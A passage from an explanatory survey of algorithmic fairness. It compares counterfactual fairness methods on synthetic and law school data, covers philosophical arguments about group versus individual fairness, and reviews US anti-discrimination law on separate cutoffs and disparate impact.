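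The guarantee is also weaker than the original definition, which holds all of a person's background variables fixed, including luck. Generali Lince and colleagues redraw luck because they consider it an outside disturbance, such as a distracting neighbor during homework. Students of a given ability therefore face the same spread of predictions in either group, but a particular student's prediction might still differ if that student had been in the other group. For example, if the applicant who ranks second from the bottom in group 0 would have ranked second from the top in group 1, the adjusted score would change from 4 to 6. Whether the adjustment meets the original definition therefore depends again on whether people would keep their rank in the other group, though only for the part of the score that ability doesn't explain.

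### How much data it takes and how well it works

Ability is usually continuous, so few people share exactly the same level. The method therefore divides the ability scale into intervals. Wide intervals mix people of different ability, but narrow ones contain too few people to estimate the ranks. Unfairness here means the squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions, averaged over ability levels. With n people and the best interval width, the remaining unfairness is at most on the order of n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many people.

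Generali Lince and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the ideal fair predictor at a faster rate. On their synthetic data, unfairness fell much faster than the bound requires, but it rose sharply when the smaller group made up less than about 5% of the population. The adjustment needs no data on true outcomes once the designer has an estimate of ability. A designer can also make only part of the adjustment. Moving each prediction halfway to its fair value leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the full increase in squared error.

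In the synthetic test, ability raised the outcome in one group and lowered it in the other, so people's ranks tended to reverse when their group changed. The original predictor had an unfairness of 0.330. Adjusting for overall parity reduced this only to 0.083, because it matched the most able members of one group with the least able members of the other. Parity within ability levels reduced it to 0.0005 but raised the typical error from 0.006 to 0.585, since group strongly affected the outcome. Predicting from ability alone, as Kusner and colleagues proposed, gave an even larger error of 0.642 because it discarded useful features.

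The second test used the law school data for black and white students and treated the hidden knowledge variable from Kusner and colleagues' causal model as ability. The table gives each result as a multiple of the original predictor's result.

| Method | Error | Unfairness within ability levels | Overall gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
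| Parity within ability levels | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |

Overall parity removed 91% of the measured unfairness, and parity within ability levels removed 99% with almost the same accuracy, so the causal model added a fairly small improvement on these data. The test was also easier than real admissions would be, because the researchers estimated each student's ability partly from the first-year grade. That grade was the outcome they were predicting, and no admissions office has it when deciding whom to admit.

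### Combining a person's two predictions

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, assume that background variables and group determine a person's features completely, and that one can work backward from features and group to the background variables. Each person then has exactly one counterfactual version. The fair prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions for the two versions:

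f_fair(x, a) = p_a f(x, a) + p_a′ f(x′, a′)

Here x′ stands for the features the person would have had in the other group, a′, and the weights are the groups' shares of the population. The person and their counterfactual version have the same two predictions and weights, so they get the same result. This makes any model counterfactually fair if the designer has the true x′. If the model is also the best possible, no other counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate.

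This formula is a limiting case of parity within ability levels. If ability and group determined every feature, each group would have only one prediction at each ability level, and averaging by rank would mean averaging the two groups' predictions.

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy any counterfactually fair predictor must lose. For squared error, the loss is the variance of A times the average squared difference between the two groups' expected outcomes for people with the same background variables. If the groups are equally large and that difference is always one grade point, the loss is 0.25, because each person's fair prediction is half a point away from their most accurate one.

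Generali Lince and colleagues compared the two methods on the law school data, using a neural network to generate counterfactual versions of students. Changing a student's group changed the original prediction by 0.136 on average. Zhou and colleagues' method reduced this change to zero but raised the error from 1.032 to 1.057. The rank method, which enforces parity within ability levels, raised the error only to 1.038 but left the average change at 0.148, slightly worse than no correction. The estimated abilities were clustered in a way that violates one of the rank method's assumptions, which put it at a disadvantage in this test. Even so, the result is consistent with its weaker guarantee, because parity within ability levels does not ensure that a particular student would get the same prediction in either group.

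The two papers disagree on whether the combined prediction counts as post-processing. The averaging needs no retraining, but in Zhou and colleagues' law school experiment, the version they recommend for estimated counterfactuals also involved training the model on those counterfactuals.

### Changing only the label

Arévalo and Oliva avoid causal models. Their method, Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions (CAFP), runs the model once with each group label and averages the two outputs:

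f_fair(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

The method keeps the features x the same and does not need to know the applicant's real group. Arévalo and Oliva redefine counterfactual fairness as f(x, 0) = f(x, 1) and describe their use of the term "counterfactual" as "purely operational". The averaged prediction is always fair by that definition.

It is generally not fair by the original definition when other features depend on group. For example, the applicant in group 1 who has $5,000 in savings would have had $7,000 in group 0. The lender's score is savings in thousands of dollars, minus one point for members of group 1, and the groups are the same size.

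| Method | Score in group 1, with $5,000 | Score in group 0, with $7,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| CAFP | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

CAFP removes the effect of the one-point penalty but not the effect of lower wages on savings.

Averaging over the label can even make a fair prediction unfair. In the red car example, the insurer's prediction X − 2A was counterfactually fair because subtracting 2A canceled the effect of race on color preference. Averaging over both labels gives X − 1. Moving a driver from group 0 to group 1 raises X by 2, so the predicted claims now rise by $200, twice as much as under the regression that ignored race.

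Arévalo and Oliva prove that the averaged prediction is independent of group if the features are independent of group. They acknowledge that this condition fails in their three datasets and that indirect effects remain. On census income data, CAFP cut the gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points for a logistic regression, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.3%. For a random forest, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The method needs little computation and reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, so it is a reasonable way to remove a model's direct use of the group label.

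Another of the paper's theorems cannot be right in general. It bounds the gap in error rates after averaging by half the average change in the model's output when the group label flips. For a model that ignores the label, this bound is zero and averaging changes nothing. But a cutoff of 7 for both groups ignores the label and accepts 61.8% of good borrowers in group 0 and 30.0% in group 1.

### When the causal model is wrong

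Methods that do model the other features need an accurate model. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the estimated features are off by at most ε, and the best predictor changes by at most L per unit change in the features, then changing a person's group changes the combined prediction by at most Lε on average.

In the savings example, L is one point per $1,000. Suppose the lender assumes that lower wages cost each member of group 1 $2,000, but the true figure is $3,000. The applicant with $5,000 still gets 5.5, but would have had $8,000 in group 0 and received 6.5. The correction is imperfect, but it reduces the difference from four points to one. Now suppose instead that group membership has no effect on savings, and members of group 1 have less because more of them live in a poor region. The applicant would then have had $5,000 in either group. The original scores would have been 4 in group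 1 and 5 in group 0, and the corrected scores would be 5.5 and 3.5, so the correction doubles the difference and reverses its direction. The lender cannot measure ε to find out which case applies, because nobody observes the counterfactual savings.

Valério et al. studied how much an audit's result depends on the causal graph, the diagram of which variables affect which. Even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. They resampled the data many times, used an algorithm to find plausible graphs for each sample, and fitted a causal model to every graph. They then counted how many people would get a different prediction if they belonged to the other group.

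A classifier that did not use the group label was tested on synthetic data with two features. The table shows how many of the people in group 0 with an unfavorable prediction would have received a favorable one if they had been in group 1.

| Assumption about the graph | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0% to 67.8% |
| Group comes before both features | 59.5% | 50.3% to 71.2% |
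| Group does not directly affect the first feature | 0.3% | 0% to 4.8% |

The last two assumptions led to nearly opposite conclusions about the same classifier, each with a fairly narrow interval. A narrow interval means that the remaining graphs give similar results, but this may be because an assumption has excluded the true graph. CAFP would not have changed any of these predictions, since the classifier did not use the label.

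Results on real data varied less across causal graphs. Valério et al. trained classifiers on COMPAS records without race, and assumed that race, age and sex causally precede criminal history. One classifier would have reversed its prediction for 28.8% of the white defendants it predicted would not reoffend if they had been black, and this figure hardly varied across graphs. Their audit also assumes no hidden variables, so agreement across its graphs does not rule out every error in the causal model.

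The estimate of ability can be wrong in a similar way. When Generali Lince and colleagues added random errors to the estimate in synthetic data, unfairness stayed below 0.05. When they let group bias from the features enter the estimate, unfairness rose in proportion to that bias before leveling off, and the corrected predictions gradually returned to the original ones.

Something similar happened with the law school data when ability was estimated with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each student's record into one number. The method cut unfairness by this measure to 20% of its original level, but the overall gap between black and white students stayed at 77%. If estimated ability were independent of race, parity at every level would have closed the overall gap too. A large remaining gap is therefore a warning that the estimate carries information about race.

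Whether overall parity reduced unfairness also depended on how ability was estimated. With the estimate from Kusner and colleagues' model, overall parity removed 91% of the unfairness. With the autoencoder's estimate, the same adjustment multiplied unfairness by 16.6, though from a tiny starting level. A second autoencoder, trained to make its estimate independent of race, restored near-parity both within ability levels and overall. But this independence does not show that the estimate measures ability, because many other quantities are also independent of race.

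Some researchers settle for a weaker goal that needs less causal knowledge. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups related variables into clusters and estimates only the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests. It then trains a model to reduce the worst unfairness across the possible ways of adjusting for other causes. The method targets interventional fairness, which compares the predictions a whole population would receive if everyone belonged to one group or the other, with certain legitimate features held at set values. A model can satisfy interventional fairness even if many individuals would receive different predictions had they belonged to the other group. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) instead weights each possible graph by how well it fits the data.

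### Where the information would come from

| Method | What it uses beyond score and group | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Parity within ability levels (Generali Lince and colleagues) | Each person's ability | A causal model or neural network fitted to past records |
| Combined predictions (Zhou and colleagues) | The features each person would have had in the other group, and the model's prediction for them | Structural equations or a generative model |
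| CAFP (Arévalo and Oliva) | The model's output under both labels | Queries to the model |

A lender can get what CAFP needs by querying any vendor's model that accepts a group label, but it can't learn from these queries how group affects savings or schooling. The other two methods require that knowledge, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that past records alone may not provide it.

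Zhou and colleagues suggest that randomized trials could provide counterfactual data in some settings, though researchers cannot randomly assign race. They also suggest generative models, which can produce realistic versions of a person in another group, but warn that these generally lack a causal model and may introduce large errors.

Evidence about particular processes is easier to obtain. The lender could use wage records for comparable jobs to find out how much less employers pay members of group 1 on average. To turn that average into a correction for one applicant, the lender would still need an assumption about how the loss varies from person to person.

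## Whether group and individual fairness conflict morally

A lender who uses separate cutoffs does not necessarily wrong anybody, even though separate cutoffs cannot guarantee either form of individual fairness. The proofs show that a rule violates a condition under some metric or causal model. That violation matters morally only if the metric or model reflects something the lender owes its applicants.

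### One principle behind both kinds of measure

Many technical papers treat group fairness and individual fairness as values that a designer must trade off against each other. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that the conflict is only apparent, because both kinds of measure can express the same principle.

Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, Aristotle's maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, and group fairness on egalitarianism. Binns mainly discusses luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should bear the results of their choices but not of circumstances they could not control. The two principles are compatible, because consistency requires somebody to decide which features make two cases alike, and egalitarianism suggests ignoring differences that come from bad luck. For example, a college might consider an applicant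 who took an exam in a second language more qualified than a native speaker with the same score. The college is comparing two individuals, but its reason for the adjustment is egalitarian.

According to Binns, the choice of measure should follow from what the decision maker believes about the cause of a disparity:

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
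| Personal choices | Similarity metric on the raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Equal calibration requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. The scores of the two hundred applicants meet this requirement, since applicants who score 5 have a 50% chance of repaying in both groups.

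Binns imagines a bank whose records show men repaying more often than women. The bank might find that its clerks gave men more time to pay, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can adjust women's records before comparing individuals, or it can equalize acceptance rates. Either way, a man may object that a "less qualified" woman got a loan instead of him. If the bank finds no such causes, it can compare the raw records or require equal calibration, and neither is likely to favor a woman over a man with the same record.

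Fairness measures conflict when they rest on different beliefs about the disparity between groups, and two group measures can also conflict. In the dispute over COMPAS risk scores, nobody could equalize both false positive rates and calibration across groups.

Binns argues that a model satisfying the Lipschitz condition is open to the same objection as group rules, that it fails to treat people as individuals, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same features. Judging each case entirely on its own details would mean giving up prediction from past cases.

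Binns is right that the principles behind group and individual fairness are compatible, but each lender still has to decide how much of the disparity between groups is unjust and whether correcting it is the lender's job.

### Two applicants who score 5

With cutoffs of 7 for group 0 and 5 for group 1, the lender refuses a group 0 applicant who scores 5 and accepts a group 1 applicant with the same score. Does the lender wrong the applicant it refuses?

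Group and individual fairness conflict morally if scores measure merit. Two applicants who each have an even chance of repaying have equal claims to a loan. Applicants in group 0 who score 6 have a stronger complaint, because the lender refuses them despite their 60% chance of repaying.

The complaint is about unequal treatment, since the repair did not take a loan from the applicant in group 0 who scores 5. The original cutoff of 7 would have refused both applicants with that score. But if the lender had money for only 60 loans, a single ranking would give one to everyone who scores 7 or more, while splitting the loans equally between the groups would exclude the ten people in group 0 who score 7.

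Someone who cares only about merit could still support separate cutoffs if the model underrated members of group 1. The case in the example is harder because the scores are accurate.

An accurate score can still reflect injustice. Suppose employers paid members of group 1 less, and their resulting lack of savings makes them more likely to default. An egalitarian may then compare people by their rank within their own group. The accepted applicant outscores 60 of the 100 people in group 1, while the refused applicant outscores only 40 of the 100 in group 0. On this view, the two applicants with a score of 5 are not alike, and the lender does not wrong the one it refuses.

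Binns draws the same conclusion about college admissions, arguing that rejected applicants with better raw scores have no complaint unless they dispute the assumption that the groups would be equal without structural bias.

But that assumption has to explain the whole difference. If low wages account for only one point of it, the accepted applicant is equivalent to someone in group 0 who scores 6, and the lender refuses applicants in group 0 with that score. Those applicants could then complain even if they agreed that the wages were unjust.

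The refused applicant might also have had bad luck unrelated to group membership, such as a long illness. Luck egalitarianism gives the lender a reason to make allowances for that too, but a rule that uses only score and group cannot do so. The accepted applicant may be one of the few members of group 1 whose employer paid them fairly. All general rules produce some cases like these, but a lender with better information could reduce their number.

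An applicant could also accept all the facts about wages and still ask why this lender should correct what employers did. Binns acknowledges that this question may be even more politically contentious than the question of causes, and that people may reasonably challenge a decision maker's authority to answer either.

The lender therefore wrongs the refused applicant if an accurate estimate of the chance of repayment determines who deserves a loan, but not if injustice explains the two-point difference and the lender has good reason to correct for it. This disagreement is about causes and responsibility, and people could have it even if they used only individual measures.

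### Whether similar treatment is enough

The refused applicant's complaint would carry more weight if fairness meant treating similar people similarly. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, rejects that definition with two cases in which everyone receives the same bad treatment. In one, a college's software recommends rejecting every applicant, including those who would do well. In the other, the designers of a tool that predicts reoffending start with a model that meets the Lipschitz condition, then raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Similar people still get similar results, but all of them have grounds to complain.

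A defender might reply that these decisions are bad or unjust without being unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would feel the need to correct a rejected student who called the decision unfair. A definition of fairness that permitted such decisions would also be less useful for making machine learning more ethical. The cases show that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness, but fairness may still require it.

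It is doubtful that violating the strict mathematical version of individual fairness always wrongs someone. Fleisher cites work by Johnson and Jordan, who point out that a formal rule of this kind would forbid sharp legal limits such as a minimum driving age. Few people think the law wrongs someone who is one day too young to drive.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) raises the separate problem that similar people may want different things. If one applicant wants a short loan with low interest and another wants a long loan with small payments, giving both the same chance of each loan could leave both worse off. A natural alternative is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own. This would not justify separate cutoffs, since someone refused under one cutoff would presumably prefer the loan that a similar applicant got under the other.

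Fleisher's most important objection is that the similarity condition presupposes judgments about fairness. Suppose one university's model favors white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's model adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and black applicants have less access to test preparation. Each model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a metric that takes race into account the way the model does. For example, the second university's metric might treat a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a black applicant who scored 1250. We need a view about which uses of race are fair before we can prefer one metric to the other.

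Defenders can reply that a metric is a useful way to collect moral judgments, and that the Lipschitz condition identifies decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher finds this promising but notes that defenders who take this view give up the claim to define fairness. The approach also depends on whose judgments go into the metric. If the judges share an implicit bias, adding more judges like them won't average it out. Fleisher therefore recommends checking group outcomes as well, since they may reveal a bias that is hard to see in individual comparisons.

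Fleisher argues that in some cases no accurate metric exists. Suppose an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. It then learns that Claire has raised her test score by 20 points, and it still can't decide. Suppose also that a metric measures each applicant's distance from Alice, an ideal applicant. Because the committee was undecided both times, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the score change. But Claire's distance must also have shrunk, because her application improved, so no metric can meet all three requirements.

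The argument assumes that if a committee can't choose between two people, it must put them at equal distances from the ideal. A defender could drop this assumption, give each distance a range of values, and use the lowest value as the limit on unequal treatment. Fleisher suggests replacing the numbers with a partial ranking, but this would constrain decisions less. The problem is less serious for a lender that cares only about repayment, which can be measured on a single scale, but it returns if the lender also wants to correct past injustice.

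### Manipulating an individually fair rule

Even with an agreed metric, a decision maker can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still target a group. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) describes two ways to do this when a model scores job applicants from 0 to 1.

An employer can flatten part of the scale by giving everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4 and lowering all higher scores by 0.1. No two people end up further apart than before, so the individual fairness condition still holds. But if one group has a larger share of its members in that range, and equal shares of both groups score above it, that group's average falls further. An employer may do this without bad intentions, for instance by sorting people into a few risk categories.

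A lender could also favor lower scores over higher ones in part of the scale. In the running example, the chance of a loan could rise by 1/9 per point up to a score of 6, fall by 1/9 per point to a score of 8, and then rise again. The chances at neighboring scores never differ by more than 1/9, so the rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the score metric. But people who score 6 have a 56% chance of a loan, while people who score 8 have a 33% chance. If one group had many members in that range, the lender could later use those members' poor repayment record against the group.

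The earthmover theorem still limits how much a lender can harm a group. Any Lipschitz rule the lender picks for the two hundred applicants, even one designed to do harm, leaves a gap in acceptance rates of at most 15.9 percentage points. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule preserves the order of scores.

Räz also shows that some metrics make the condition almost meaningless. Suppose the files contain enough detail, such as fingerprints, to tell any two people apart, and the metric puts every pair of different people at distance 1. Then every rule satisfies the condition. Räz uses this case to dispute Binns's claim that individual fairness always generalizes about people, since a decision maker could treat each person as unique. Räz's objection is correct, but the same metric would also permit any kind of discrimination.

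Defenders of fairness through awareness can answer that its purpose is to have people choose a metric openly, and that a bad metric can be criticized. Räz agrees that decision makers should state their moral choices but sees no reason why they must do so through a metric. Räz recommends combining individual and group measures and, in some contexts, requiring a rule to preserve the order of scores.

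### Comparing groups by their base rates

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, proposes applying the idea behind the Lipschitz condition to groups. The proposed criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome.

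Eva's main reason is that nobody has a principled way to measure similarity between individuals. One could train a second model to find the features that best predict the outcome and base the metric on those. But then someone would have to check whether the second model is fair, and using the Lipschitz condition for this would require another metric. Several models may also be equally accurate but rely on different features, which would give different metrics. Groups are easier to compare because they have base rates.

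The scores of the two hundred applicants pass Eva's test exactly. On average, the model gives group 0 a 55% chance of repaying and group 1 a 40.7% chance, and these match the share of each group that would repay.

Eva designed base rate tracking for scores. If it were applied to loan decisions, both of the lender's rules would fail it. The common cutoff of 7 leaves a 25-point gap in acceptance rates, which is more than the 14.3-point difference in repayment justifies. Cutoffs of 7 and 5 leave no gap, even though repayment differs. But Eva also notes that one might consider accurate scores fair and still favor a disadvantaged group when making decisions. A lender that used separate cutoffs for this reason could still meet base rate tracking in its scores.

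Defenders of individual fairness can point to a case that base rate tracking misses. If the lender swapped the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group, the group's average score would stay the same, but the swap could violate the Lipschitz condition, given a suitable metric.

Eva replies that this advantage has no practical value until somebody finds such a metric, and that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect large-scale swaps. This is a good answer if a lender mistreats many people, but one swap would barely change any group's error rate, and the strong applicant would still lose a loan. Base rate tracking also relies on a moral judgment, because it accepts differences in base rates as a reason for different scores. Someone who thinks unfair wages caused those differences might not accept that judgment.

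### Open cutoffs and hidden adjustments

Separate cutoffs make the different treatment visible, which gives them a moral advantage over some other ways to narrow a gap. Anyone who knows that the cutoffs are 7 and 5 can see how much the lender is favoring group 1 and ask for a justification. Cutoffs for demographic parity also keep the order of scores within each group, so a lender can't use them to pick a group's weakest members, as happens in the self-fulfilling prophecy.

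Some methods use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions with it. Lipton and colleagues call these disparate learning processes. Such methods may look fairer to individuals, because two people with the same features get the same result whatever their group.

Lipton and colleagues argue that this appearance is misleading. If other features are correlated with group membership, the model can narrow the gap by giving higher scores for those features, which indirectly treats the groups differently. Suppose that most members of group 1 live in one district, and the model learns to raise the scores of everyone there. Members of group 0 in that district also benefit, while members of group 1 who live elsewhere do not. The model now discriminates within each group by district, which may have little to do with repayment.

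*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a similar problem in graduate admissions. A model can reach demographic parity between men and women by favoring applicants in subfields that have historically attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This puts women who apply to study machine learning at a disadvantage, even though the policy is intended to help women. It could also discourage women from entering the fields where they are scarce.

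Lipton and colleagues proved that hidden methods generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal acceptance rates than separate cutoffs do, and compared the two on several real datasets. They conclude that openly treating groups differently is better if the goal is to equalize rates.

Their argument doesn't establish that anyone should equalize rates. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that reducing a measured disparity without considering its causes may do long-term harm, and the warning applies to separate cutoffs too. Lowering group 1's cutoff to 5 produces 25 additional loans, and on average 11 or 12 of those borrowers would default. Whether the lower cutoff benefits group 1 depends partly on what happens to the borrowers who default.

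### What American law permits

Group outcomes matter under American employment law, but the law prohibits the open method. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, an employer may not "use different cutoff scores" on a hiring or promotion test, or otherwise change anyone's result, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Cutoffs of 7 and 5 would therefore be illegal if the two hundred people were job applicants, the scores came from a hiring test and the groups were races. The law would also forbid the employer from ranking candidates within their own race and hiring the same share of each race. The legal article *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* describes the provision as a bar on "race norming", the usual name for that kind of adjustment.

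Under the same section of the U.S. Code, a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if the employer applies it equally to everyone. The Supreme Court established this doctrine, called disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for certain jobs. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, these requirements were discriminatory even without proof of intent, because they disproportionately excluded black workers and had no connection to job performance.

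Under the statute, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can also win by identifying an acceptable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A single cutoff for everyone can be the disputed practice. In a case published by Leagle, a federal appeals court considered how an employer must justify a cutoff on an entry-level exam.

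An employer can therefore respond to a disparity by changing the test or the common cutoff, but not by setting a separate cutoff for each group. With a cutoff of 5 for everyone, the employer in the example would accept 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The ratio of group 1's acceptance rate to group 0's would rise from 38% to 67%. The statute does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment merely because its numbers are low.

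Under these rules, a disparity between groups gives a court a reason to examine the test, and the employer can defend the test by showing that it measures something the job requires. The law thus lets employers select on merit without assuming that every test measures it, so it doesn't fit a simple contrast between group and individual fairness.

The ban applies less clearly to hidden adjustments. A model trained to close a racial gap may have a single cutoff, but a court could find that the employer altered the results on the basis of race. Another provision prohibits any employment practice in which race or sex is a motivating factor. Even so, the statute most plainly prohibits the method that Lipton and colleagues prefer for its openness.

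The ban on different cutoffs covers employment tests, so it does not apply to the lender. Lenders are subject to separate laws against discrimination. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* that disparate impact claims have also been possible under equal credit and fair housing laws.

Federal policy turned against such claims on April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include this liability. It also instructs the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which bars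 racial discrimination in federally funded programs. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the attorney general must consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order goes beyond new cases, pushing agencies to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions based on disparate impact. The order covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, among other agencies, so the change affects lenders as well as employers.

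An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private parties can still sue under the employment law. *Title VII's Classification Bar* (Morenoff, 2026) describes how litigants use employers' mandatory annual workforce reports to argue that neutral policies have a disparate impact. The order also leaves the 1991 ban in place, so an employer that wants to reduce a racial gap in test results still can't set different cutoffs by race.
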